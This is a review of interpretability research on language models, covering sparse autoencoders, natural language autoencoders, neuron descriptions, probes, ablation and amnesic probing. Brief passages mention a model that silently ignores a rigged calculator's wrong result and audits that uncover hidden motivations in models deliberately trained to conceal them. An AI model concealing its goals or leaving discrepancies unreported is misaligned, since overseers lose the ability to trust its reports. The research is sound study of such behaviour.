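Researchers also use SAEs to form hypotheses about things other than the model. In one study that Peng and colleagues describe, Movva and colleagues wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They used a neural network to convert each headline into a list of numbers, trained an SAE on these lists, picked the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model label them. This produced hypotheses of the form "headlines that mention X get more clicks".

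Such a hypothesis is about headlines and their readers. To check it, a researcher can mark the headlines that mention X and count the clicks, without using the neural network again. By contrast, the hypothesis that Claude planned to write "rabbit" is about the model. Counting rhymes in a collection of poems could not confirm it, because the researcher has to change the feature and see what happens.

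Researchers can easily mistake a pattern in the collection of text they search for a pattern in the model. Suppose that an SAE feature is active on sentences with a plural subject followed by a singular noun, and that most of the examples come from legal documents. A researcher might conclude that the model links this construction with law, but the collection might contain few such sentences from other sources.

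The distinction also affects how strongly the evidence supports Peng and colleagues' position. When an SAE beat other ways of generating hypotheses, such as prompting a language model or counting phrases, the hypotheses were about datasets. The rhyming and addition examples show that researchers can discover something about a model by studying its inner workings, but not that they would have missed it otherwise.

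Movva and colleagues also looked for features that predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, using the kind of data that developers train models on. They found that people often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. This is a hypothesis about human judgements, but it would be useful to a developer who plans to train a model on them.

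### Natural language autoencoders

With an SAE, someone still has to work out what each feature means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list of features with ordinary text. Their method, published by Anthropic in May 2026, uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally enter, and writes a short description of it. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only this description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the activation and AV and AR are the two copies, training minimises the average value of

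‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its description leads to a better reconstruction. This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, and some early runs produced gibberish. The team therefore first trained both copies on text summaries written by another Claude model, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of those summaries. After the full training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, compared with 30% to 40% after the training on summaries alone.

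The best example in the paper concerns a fault in Claude Opus 4.6. Saved copies of the model from early in training sometimes answered an English question in Russian or another foreign language. When the researchers generated descriptions for one such conversation, the descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the user had written anything that might suggest it. The only obvious clue was the word "vodka", which came later, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". They then examined five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language the model would answer in long before it switched, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

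The model seemed to be searching for hints of the user's "real" native language. The descriptions led the team to guess that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found faulty examples of exactly this kind, which confirmed the guess.

In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer while reading the question and relied on that answer. Attribution graphs, which estimate how internal features contribute to an output, supported this account. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend working in this order generally, using the descriptions to form hypotheses with little effort and then checking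 them with more demanding methods.

The verbalizer's descriptions need checking because they often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. But these comparisons cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that claims about the model's reasoning may be wrong in the same way and are harder to verify.

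Šekrst and Geld object to the training criterion. A description that lets the reconstructor rebuild an activation must contain enough information to identify it, but need not be correct about what the activation does. For the hidden state at "cabinet", the description "a sentence about the keys to a cabinet" might be enough for a good reconstruction, but a researcher could not learn from it whether the model uses the fact that "keys" is plural to choose the verb. In the cases above, the support comes from the separate checks, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues would probably agree.

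Later results show that descriptions can become less useful even as reconstruction improves. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained several of these autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Scores on all their tests improved early in training. After that, the reconstructions kept getting better, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying the period when a book was written or the technique behind the answer to a maths problem. They suggest that the descriptions may lose information that contributes little to reconstruction as they gain information that contributes more.

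They also provide evidence that the method can reveal information a model does not report when asked. Qwen3-8B was asked to judge an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book, given either the text or descriptions of a few activations from the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, which leaves less room for the descriptions to improve accuracy.

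### Reading neurons again

All these methods add a second network because ordinary neurons seemed too confusing to study. Researchers at Goodfire challenged this assumption in November 2026. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that early results were poor. In a 2023 study of a tiny language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found the same year that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. For the newer Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job in each direction, positive or negative, and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

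One reason for the difference, according to the essay, is that researchers mistook related meanings for unrelated ones. A neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Without this history, the neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture. Weak tools added to the confusion. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions because the researchers' tool showed only the words that came before. They later noticed that the neuron often became active when the next word was "boat".

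In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) offer more systematic evidence from another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so researchers can concentrate on the moments when a neuron is strongly active. For these moments, they traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single function, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

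The team then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a random passage will rarely involve the topic a neuron responds to, such as Colorado. A harder test required the model to predict the neuron's activation token by token. When the researchers replaced the real activations with these predictions, they avoided 73% of the avoidable damage from removing the neuron. They could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

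Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how strong an activation has to be to count and on what one considers a single job. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) argues that it matters which texts Goodfire used, because people want interpretability partly to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. testingthewaters asks for tests on nonsense, on patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt, and on attempts to trick the model into harmful behaviour.

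*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021), an earlier study, shows how serious this problem can be. The researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in BERT, a language model from Google. Within one dataset, these sentences often seemed to share a clear meaning, but in another dataset, the same neuron seemed to mean something else. Each dataset contains only some kinds of sentence, so its strongest examples may show only part of what the neuron responds to. For example, a researcher who looked only at political news might find that a neuron responds most strongly to "voters", "senators" and "protesters", but could not tell from these words whether it responds to plural nouns or to groups of people.

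Goodfire's specially written texts partly address this by showing that the descriptions hold beyond the collected examples. But they test only cases that the description predicts, so a description can pass and still miss a second function that nobody thought to write a text for.

### Choosing between hypotheses

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether tools that read activations help researchers work out which of several plausible hypotheses is right. They first needed many odd behaviours with known causes, so they built a system called CHIVE to find them.

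CHIVE gives a model thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. A language model picks out unexpected behaviours. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways to see which changes affect the behaviour, and a separate judge checks how well the experiments support the agent's conclusion. In one example, the model Gemma-3-27B described code containing a function whose inputs were named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, which showed that the original names were causing it.

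The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a certain edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Even the false claims were plausible enough for the agent to consider them worth testing. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, either without further help or with one of three tools: an SAE, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

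None of the tools helped Opus rank true claims above false ones. The researchers tested it on 1,294 claims about Gemma, varying how often it could use each tool and how many tokens it could examine. Its ranking score, where 1 is perfect, changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is indistinguishable from no change. The results were similar for Qwen3-8B and when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions.

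The outputs influenced Opus's predictions, but they misled it about as often as they helped. They usually included both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never a causal connection between the two. The natural language autoencoder's output described such a connection for only 0.6% of the true claims. Given the cabinet sentence, such a tool might output "plural noun", "cabinet" and "verb expected next" without indicating that the plural noun determines the verb.

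Bazzani and Mossing ran into a similar limit. They tried to use their descriptions to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor a better design improved the results. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

Karvonen and colleagues did not let the tools change anything inside the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment itself. Their result therefore does not apply to activation patching or other interventions. They also point out that the same kinds of tool have helped in tests where researchers deliberately trained a model to hide something. In one such test, according to Anthropic, an AI investigator discovered a model's hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% without one.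 Such training often leaves traces of a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, so the concept stands out. The cause of a natural mistake is harder to pick out because it is usually already in the prompt, among many other things that the model represents.

One possible defence of these tools is that they are meant for generating hypotheses and should not be judged on choosing between them, but Karvonen and colleagues doubt that generating hypotheses is the difficult part. They took the four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had traced a behaviour to its cause, including the switch to Russian and the rigged calculator. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for the five most likely explanations. In every case, the correct explanation was among the first three in at least six out of ten attempts. For the language switch, Claude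 Opus 4.1 ranked the faulty training data first in nine out of ten attempts, while Opus 4.5 did so in three.

This is a strong challenge, but it is based on only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions of the behaviour already knew the answers. A developer also can't tell from a list of guesses which one to investigate first. In the Russian case, the repeated early references to the language were a reason to search the training data for mismatched translations. Karvonen and colleagues also accept that the tools can be useful for scanning large numbers of conversations for something unusual, when there is no particular behaviour to explain yet.

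### Exploring with prompts

CHIVE finds and tests hypotheses without looking inside the model, and each investigation costs about two dollars. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue that this approach deserves more respect. They distinguish exploratory prompting, in which a researcher tries new inputs to discover unexpected behaviour, from prompting studies, which vary the input systematically to confirm a hypothesis. Both differ from prompt engineering, which aims only to find wording that works.

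Holtzman and Tan point out that researchers discovered many of the most important facts about language models by trying out prompts. One example is that models solve more maths problems when the prompt asks them to think step by step. Another is that an early version of GPT-4 seemed to have a range of surprising abilities, some of which turned out to be fragile when researchers tested them with further prompts. For instance, the model could decode a simple cipher but had trouble encoding the same one. Holtzman and Tan claim that interpretability, by contrast, has mostly confirmed what researchers already suspected. They specifically criticise SAEs, which they consider an unreliable way to look for unknown concepts when one could simply try out prompts.

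Their examples are mainly about what models can do, and prompting is clearly a good way to discover that. It works less well for information that a model uses but does not express, such as an essay writer's native language in Bazzani and Mossing's experiment. It also does not show how the model produces a behaviour. GPT-2's better results with plural subjects might lead someone to guess that language models treat the singular as the default, but Solinsky and Pakhomov had to remove internal features in Pythia-70m to test that idea there.

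## Finding linguistic features in a model's hidden states

Researchers who already know which linguistic feature they are looking for can train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the feature from the model's hidden states. For example, a probe might take the hidden state at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" and predict whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe is right about new sentences, the hidden state probably contains that information. How safe this inference is depends on the probe, and researchers have argued about it for years.

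### Training a probe

The researcher first collects sentences and labels each one for the feature, in this case "singular" or "plural" depending on its subject. Many studies use existing collections in which linguists have marked parts of speech and sentence structure. Next, the researcher runs the sentences through the model and saves the hidden states at one position and layer. The researcher then trains a classifier to predict the labels from some of these hidden states and tests it on the rest.

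Researchers keep the model's own weights frozen throughout because training could otherwise rearrange its representations to suit the task, as Tenney, Das and Pavlick explain in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019).

The simplest common type is the linear probe:

p(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the hidden state, A is a matrix with one row of weights per label, and b is a list of offsets. Each row gives one score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as it does with the model's logits. With two labels, the probe reduces to a single direction w and an offset c, and predicts "plural" when w · h + c is above zero.

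Some researchers use a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) instead. This is a small neural network that can also detect patterns no single direction captures.

A probe for sentence structure looks much like a parser, a program that analyses the grammar of sentences. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) attributes the difference mainly to the researcher's intent. People build parsers to be as accurate as possible, but they use probes to examine another model, so the most accurate probe is not necessarily the most informative.

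### Reading a syntax tree from distances

Sentence structure is harder to probe than grammatical number because it connects words. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether hidden states contain a sentence's whole dependency tree, in which every word except the root attaches to exactly one other word. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", one link joins "keys" to the verb. "Cabinet" is next to the verb in the sentence but two or three links away in the tree, depending on how the grammar treats "to". Hewitt and Manning point out that tree distance could explain how a model gets agreement right despite attractors, since the verb is closer in the tree to its subject than to any attractor.

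Their structural probe looks for a matrix B that turns distances between hidden states into distances in the tree:

d(i, j) ≈ ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here d(i, j) is the number of links between words i and j. The probe subtracts one hidden state from the other, multiplies the difference by B, squares the resulting numbers and adds them up. For "keys" and "rust", the result should be close to 1. Training adjusts B to make the following error as small as possible on average, where n is the number of words in a sentence and the sum runs over all pairs:

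(1/n²) Σ | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

The same matrix B has to work for every sentence. Researchers draw a tree from the predicted distances by connecting all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) includes a proof that the true distances fully determine the tree's shape.

The distances between words in a syntax tree do not determine which of two linked words depends on the other, or whether the link joins a verb to its subject or its object. To recover the direction, Hewitt and Manning trained another matrix so that the squared length of a word's transformed hidden state matches the word's distance from the root of the tree. A later extension, the polar probe, also represents the type of link, using angles.

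Hewitt and Manning tested the probe on ELMo, which is based on LSTMs, and BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words. Unlike pythia-1b, BERT reads the text on both sides of each word. On sentences from the Penn Treebank, an annotated collection, the probe recovered 82.5% of the links from layer 15 of the larger BERT and 77.0% from ELMo. Linking each word to the next gave 48.9%, and the strongest baseline, an untrained LSTM layer on top of ELMo's word vectors, reached 59.8%. The probe also found the root of 90.1% of sentences with BERT, compared with 64.4% for the same baseline.

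Each of BERT's hidden states had 1,024 numbers, but B could reduce these to 64 or 128 without lowering accuracy, so the tree information took up only a small part of that space.

Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that a deep neural network used as a probe would almost certainly recover more links in the parse tree. They chose a weaker probe to test the strict hypothesis that distances between hidden states match distances in the tree.

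Results from BERT need careful interpretation when researchers study how a model predicts the next word, because BERT's hidden state for a word can include information from later words. In "The keys to the cabinet are", BERT's hidden state for "cabinet" can encode the plural from "are", whereas pythia-1b computes its hidden state for "cabinet" from only that word and the ones before it.

### The layers of BERT

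Language systems traditionally worked as a pipeline. One step tagged parts of speech and another analysed sentence structure. Later steps found names, worked out who did what to whom, and resolved coreference, for example by matching pronouns with the people they refer to. Tenney and colleagues asked whether the 24 layers of the larger BERT follow a similar order.

They trained probes for eight tasks and measured depth in two ways. One kind of probe received a weighted average of all the layers and learned the weights sₗ along with the task:

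h = γ Σ sₗ hₗ

The weights add up to one, γ is a scaling factor, and a high weight suggests that the layer is useful for the task. The researchers also trained a series of probes with access to more and more layers. They recorded how much the score improved with each one:

Δₗ = Score(layers 0 to l) − Score(layers 0 to l − 1)

On both measures, the average depth followed the traditional order, with parts of speech first, then phrases, dependency links, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across most of the network. The smaller BERT followed the same general order.

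Tenney and colleagues' own examples suggest that BERT does not strictly perform these steps one after another, though many readers took the findings to mean that it does. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. After identifying Toronto as what "he" had "smoked", they relabelled it as an organisation, meaning the sports team. Information from a later step had changed the answer to an earlier one.

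The two measures also point to different layers. The largest improvements came mostly in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to the probe guessing many answers from shallow statistics. In one dataset, the probe already got 89% of part-of-speech tags right before the first layer. The average depth of a task may therefore depend partly on how many easy examples the dataset contains.

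A 2022 paper by Niu and colleagues re-examined the evidence and, according to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), argues that depth alone doesn't fully explain the pattern. In *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda also prefer a gradual account, in which processing stages overlap. Among 56 studies that compared layers, the middle layers most often gave the best results for syntax, but the studies usually describe syntactic information as stronger there without claiming that it is absent elsewhere.

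### What if the probe learns the task itself?

The main objection to probing is that a high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model represents. The hidden state at "keys" usually identifies the word, so a powerful probe could memorise that "keys" is plural and "cabinet" is singular, even if the model had no general representation of number. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if hidden states preserve everything about the input, a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

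Their solution is to train the same kind of probe on a control task that it can solve only by memorising. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. "Keys" might always count as singular and "to" as plural. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

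Suppose that one probe identifies grammatical number with 97% accuracy and learns random labels with 90% accuracy, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, is 7 points. Another probe scores 96% and 75%, for a selectivity of 21 points. The first probe is slightly more accurate, but it memorises so well that it could have scored highly even if the model did not represent number. The second probe's result is better evidence that the model does, because the probe scores almost as high on the real task despite memorising much less well.

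Hewitt and Liang found differences of this size when they probed ELMo for 45 parts of speech. The table shows accuracy and selectivity in percentage points.

| Hidden states | Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
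| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained LSTM layer | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The large MLP scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task, but was far better at memorising. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably help. On dependency links, the large MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, so its accuracy alone was very weak evidence that the hidden states encode those links.

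The probes also made different mistakes. In "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP tended to label "Systems" as a plural proper noun, although the annotators had marked it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a name into a category that the model itself may not represent.

Selectivity also matters when comparing layers. Probes predict parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, where they barely beat probes on an untrained network. However, probes on the second layer are more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer may do well because they can identify the word more easily. The same problem could affect any ranking of layers by accuracy alone, including rankings of BERT's layers.

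One weakness of control tasks is that their scores depend on the model's layer as well as the probe. The same type of linear probe learned the random labels better from layer 1 than from layer 2. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) obtains labels by prompting the model instead of training a separate classifier on its hidden states. This method scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on random labels. The gap between those scores would make it look like the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that the model's representations can't help with random labels.

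The standard control task also suits some questions better than others. For example, giving "cabinet" a random label does not test whether a probe at that position has detected traces of "keys" and memorised that "keys" is plural. Researchers can check this by testing the probe only on subjects absent from its training data. A probe that found a general direction for plural subjects should succeed on a new subject such as "geese", while one that learned a list of nouns should fail.

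Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the way to check a probe. They write that when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the probe relied on spurious features.

In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed description-length probing, which takes into account how hard it is for a probe to learn the labels. It measures how few bits are needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. If the probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. In one version, the probe is trained on the first block of labels and used to encode the second, then trained on both and used to encode the third, and so on. The total length includes the labels sent before the probe had learned much.

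Encoding the singular or plural labels of 1,000 nouns, half of them plural, would take 1,000 bits without a probe. Suppose that one probe does no better than chance for the first 100 examples, then gives every correct label a probability of 95%. It needs about 167 bits in total. Another probe memorises individual words and takes 500 examples to reach the same level, so it needs about 537 bits. Their final accuracy is the same, but the shorter description suggests that the feature was easier for the first probe to extract. The result still depends on the type of probe and the order of the examples.

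Results from smaller training sets support counting the effort a probe needs to find a feature. According to Hewitt and Liang, Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that probes could predict parts of speech almost as well from an untrained network as from trained ones. When they gave the probes less training data, the trained networks clearly did better. Hewitt and Liang found that smaller training sets also made probes for parts of speech more selective, but made probes for dependency links much less accurate.

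### Probing newer models

Most of the evidence still comes from English and older models. Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers, published up to July 2025. Of these, 69% tested only English, and BERT and its variants accounted for 58% of the results. Among 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. The reviewers caution that researchers are more likely to publish positive results. Probing has become less common, possibly because more people know its limitations.

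Li and Subramani applied the method to newer models and other languages, probing 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. They distinguished a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, from its lexeme, or base word. For example, "walked" has the same lexeme as "walk" and the same inflection as "jumped".

In English, linear probes identified inflection with 90% to 100% accuracy at almost every layer. Accuracy for the base word started at 80% to 100% and fell in later layers. Grammatical form thus seems to stay accessible throughout the models, while the base word becomes harder to identify. Li and Subramani suggest this may be because inflection constrains which forms can appear. They also point out that there are far more base words than inflections, so part of the gap could arise because identifying the base word is a harder task.

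Selectivity, measured with the control tasks, was 40 to 60 points for inflection but close to zero for base words, so even the high early scores for base words are weak evidence of anything beyond memorisation. MLPs were generally less selective than linear probes, as Hewitt and Liang had found with ELMo.

Turkish was the hardest language. Probes identified its inflections with about 80% to 90% accuracy, and accuracy for base words fell from 95% in early layers to 25% in later ones. Turkish words have many forms, most of them rare, and in general probes made most of their mistakes on rare forms. Good results in English may therefore be weak evidence that a probe will work in a language with more forms per word.

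Some grammatical information seems to carry over between languages. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), researchers trained probes to detect grammaticality on English sentences, using five models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, and then tested the probes on other languages. This test is more demanding than training a new probe for each language, since the probe cannot simply memorise the words of the test language. The researchers conclude that the models have partly language-general representations of grammaticality.

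Structural probes also work on newer models, but tests on controlled sentences have revealed problems that don't show up in average scores. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural and polar probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT. Overall, the probes recovered syntactic links far better than simple baselines, but they tended to link words that were close together. When the researchers separated a subject from its verb with adverbs, as in "The cat quickly and silently walks", a distance of three words reduced accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Links deep inside a complex sentence were also hard to recover.

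The probes did badly on sentences such as "The mouse by the cat moves", which has the same structure as the cabinet example. The noun next to the verb misled them, especially when both nouns had the same number. They should therefore do worse on "The key to the cabinet" than on "The keys to the cabinet". Pythia-1b chooses the right verb in most sentences of this kind, which suggests that the errors may come partly from the probes, although the studies used different models.

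It is less clear how well the probes work on unusual words. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the predictability of words had little effect, and they expect probes to work better on nonsense than on long or deeply nested sentences. But they cite *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* as evidence that probes don't generalise to sentences with made-up words.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, offer an explanation of why linear probes work at all. They suggest that a hidden state is approximately a sum of pairs, each combining a word with its role in the sentence:

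h ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

In "the actor will see the chef", one f stands for "actor" and its r stands for "subject". The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in f by every number in r, and W and b convert the result into a hidden state. If hidden states are built this way, a linear probe can recover the subject by reversing the combination for that role.

Probes read the subject, verb and object from the hidden state at the full stop with high accuracy in three recent models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. The formula explained more than 60% of the variation in those hidden states, and probes the researchers built from it performed about as well as ordinary ones. However, every sentence had the same structure, with the subject as the first noun, so the experiment can't show whether the models represent "subject" or only "first noun". Sentences with attractors or a different word order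 could help distinguish the two.

### Present in the model, but not necessarily used

Even a selective probe shows only that information is available. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models with better syntax probe scores also have better grammar. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 models with up to 8 billion weights, then tested the models on BLiMP, a behavioural test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence.

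None of the probes significantly predicted overall performance. Structural probe scores explained about 5% of the differences between models on the whole test and less than 1% on subject-verb agreement. The only significant link was with anaphor agreement, as in "Many girls insulted themselves". Agarwal and colleagues treat this result cautiously because a control probe trained on word similarity rather than syntax also predicted performance on one of the grammatical tasks.

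The researchers then looked at individual sentences from difficult parts of the test. For agreement, they checked whether the probe had found the link between the subject and the verb. The probe's success or failure matched the model's on the same pair in only 40% to 60% of cases, which is not much better than guessing.

These results make it unwise to choose between two models by their probe scores when the aim is better grammar. They do not prove that the models ignore syntactic information. The probes may have missed links that the models did represent, as the problems with attractors suggest, and a score for the whole tree also includes many links that don't matter for the verb. Graichen and colleagues found a similar mismatch across the literature, where models handle some grammatical phenomena much better than others but probes succeed about equally often on all of them.

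A probe can help a developer find out why a model writes "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". If a selective linear probe, tested on new nouns, detects from the hidden state at "cabinet" that the subject is plural, the developer can conclude that this information has reached the position where the model predicts the verb. The developer should then look for the fault in how later components use it. If the probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that the probe can't detect.

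A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the plural to choose the verb. The model might keep track of number for another purpose, such as choosing "they" later in the text, while the verb depends on the nearest noun. To find out, the developer has to remove or swap the information and see whether the verb changes.

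## Testing whether the model uses a feature it encodes

Researchers use three main kinds of intervention to test whether a model relies on information that a probe can detect. They can switch off part of the network, erase a feature from its hidden states, or replace an activation with one from another sentence.

### Switching units off

The simplest intervention is ablation: setting an activation to a fixed value, usually zero, and letting the rest of the network run normally. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) used ablation in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* to find out how an LSTM tracks grammatical number. Their network had two layers of 650 units and was trained only to predict words in Wikipedia articles. They ablated one unit at a time and tested the network on sentences such as "the boy near the car greets the guy", with every combination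 of singular and plural nouns before the verb.

Two of the 1,300 units had an exceptional effect. Without unit 776, accuracy on plural subjects followed by a singular noun, as in "the boys near the car", fell from 92% to 48%, which is no better than guessing. Without unit 988, accuracy on singular subjects followed by a plural noun fell from 87% to 54%. Neither ablation lowered accuracy by ten points or more when the subject had the other grammatical number. "The keys to the cabinet" follows the same pattern as "the boys near the car", so this network would probably need unit 776 to get it right.

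The activity of the two units fits this role. Each stores a value when a subject of its own grammatical number appears, keeps it past the next noun, and then favours the matching verb forms. Another unit, strongly connected to these two, tracks whether a phrase separates the subject from its verb. According to a follow-up paper, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), such "syntax units" could signal when the number units should store and release their information.

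Switching off single units did no harm when the verb came right after the subject. To find out why, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from all units except 776 and 988. It worked well at first, but became systematically wrong once the network had read a second noun with a different number, because the other units were tracking the number of the most recent noun. Those units are enough for easy sentences, but when a noun with a different number comes between the subject and the verb, the network depends on units 776 and 988.

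The choice of test sentences also mattered. On the natural sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected, switching off unit 776 lowered accuracy from 94% to 75%, but switching off unit 988 had no comparable effect. A researcher who used only those sentences would have missed unit 988, the singular unit.

### Erasing a feature from hidden states

Testing units one by one works less well when a feature is spread over many of them. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore erased whole features. They begin with a linear probe. If the probe relies on a direction w, they remove the part of each hidden state h that lies along it:

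h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

The product w · h′ is always zero, so this probe now gives the same output for every sentence. A new probe might still find the feature in a different direction, so researchers train one, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they pass the altered hidden states to the rest of the model and measure how much worse its predictions become.

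Removing anything from a hidden state may do damage, even if it is unrelated to the feature, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. They erased six features from the last layer of the smaller BERT, whose hidden states have 768 numbers. The input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT was right 94% of the time before the erasure. All figures in the table except the number of directions are percentages.

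| Erased feature | Probe accuracy before | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
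| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probe identified where a phrase starts with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet erasing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Erasing the broad part of speech lowered their accuracy by 32 points, far more than removing random directions did. Across the six features, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a feature hurt predictions. Six features is a small sample, and erasing them required removing different numbers of directions, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a model can encode a feature without using it at that layer.

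The result for dependency links is less convincing. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs this information, but they had to remove 738 of 768 directions to erase it, and removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. When they repeated the experiment with the target word masked, so that BERT predicted it from context, both removals gave exactly the same accuracy.

The researchers also checked whether erasure had removed more than the intended feature. They gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the broad part of speech, so the loss of that feature could account for the damage. For dependency links, accuracy recovered only to 74%, which means the erasure had also removed other information.

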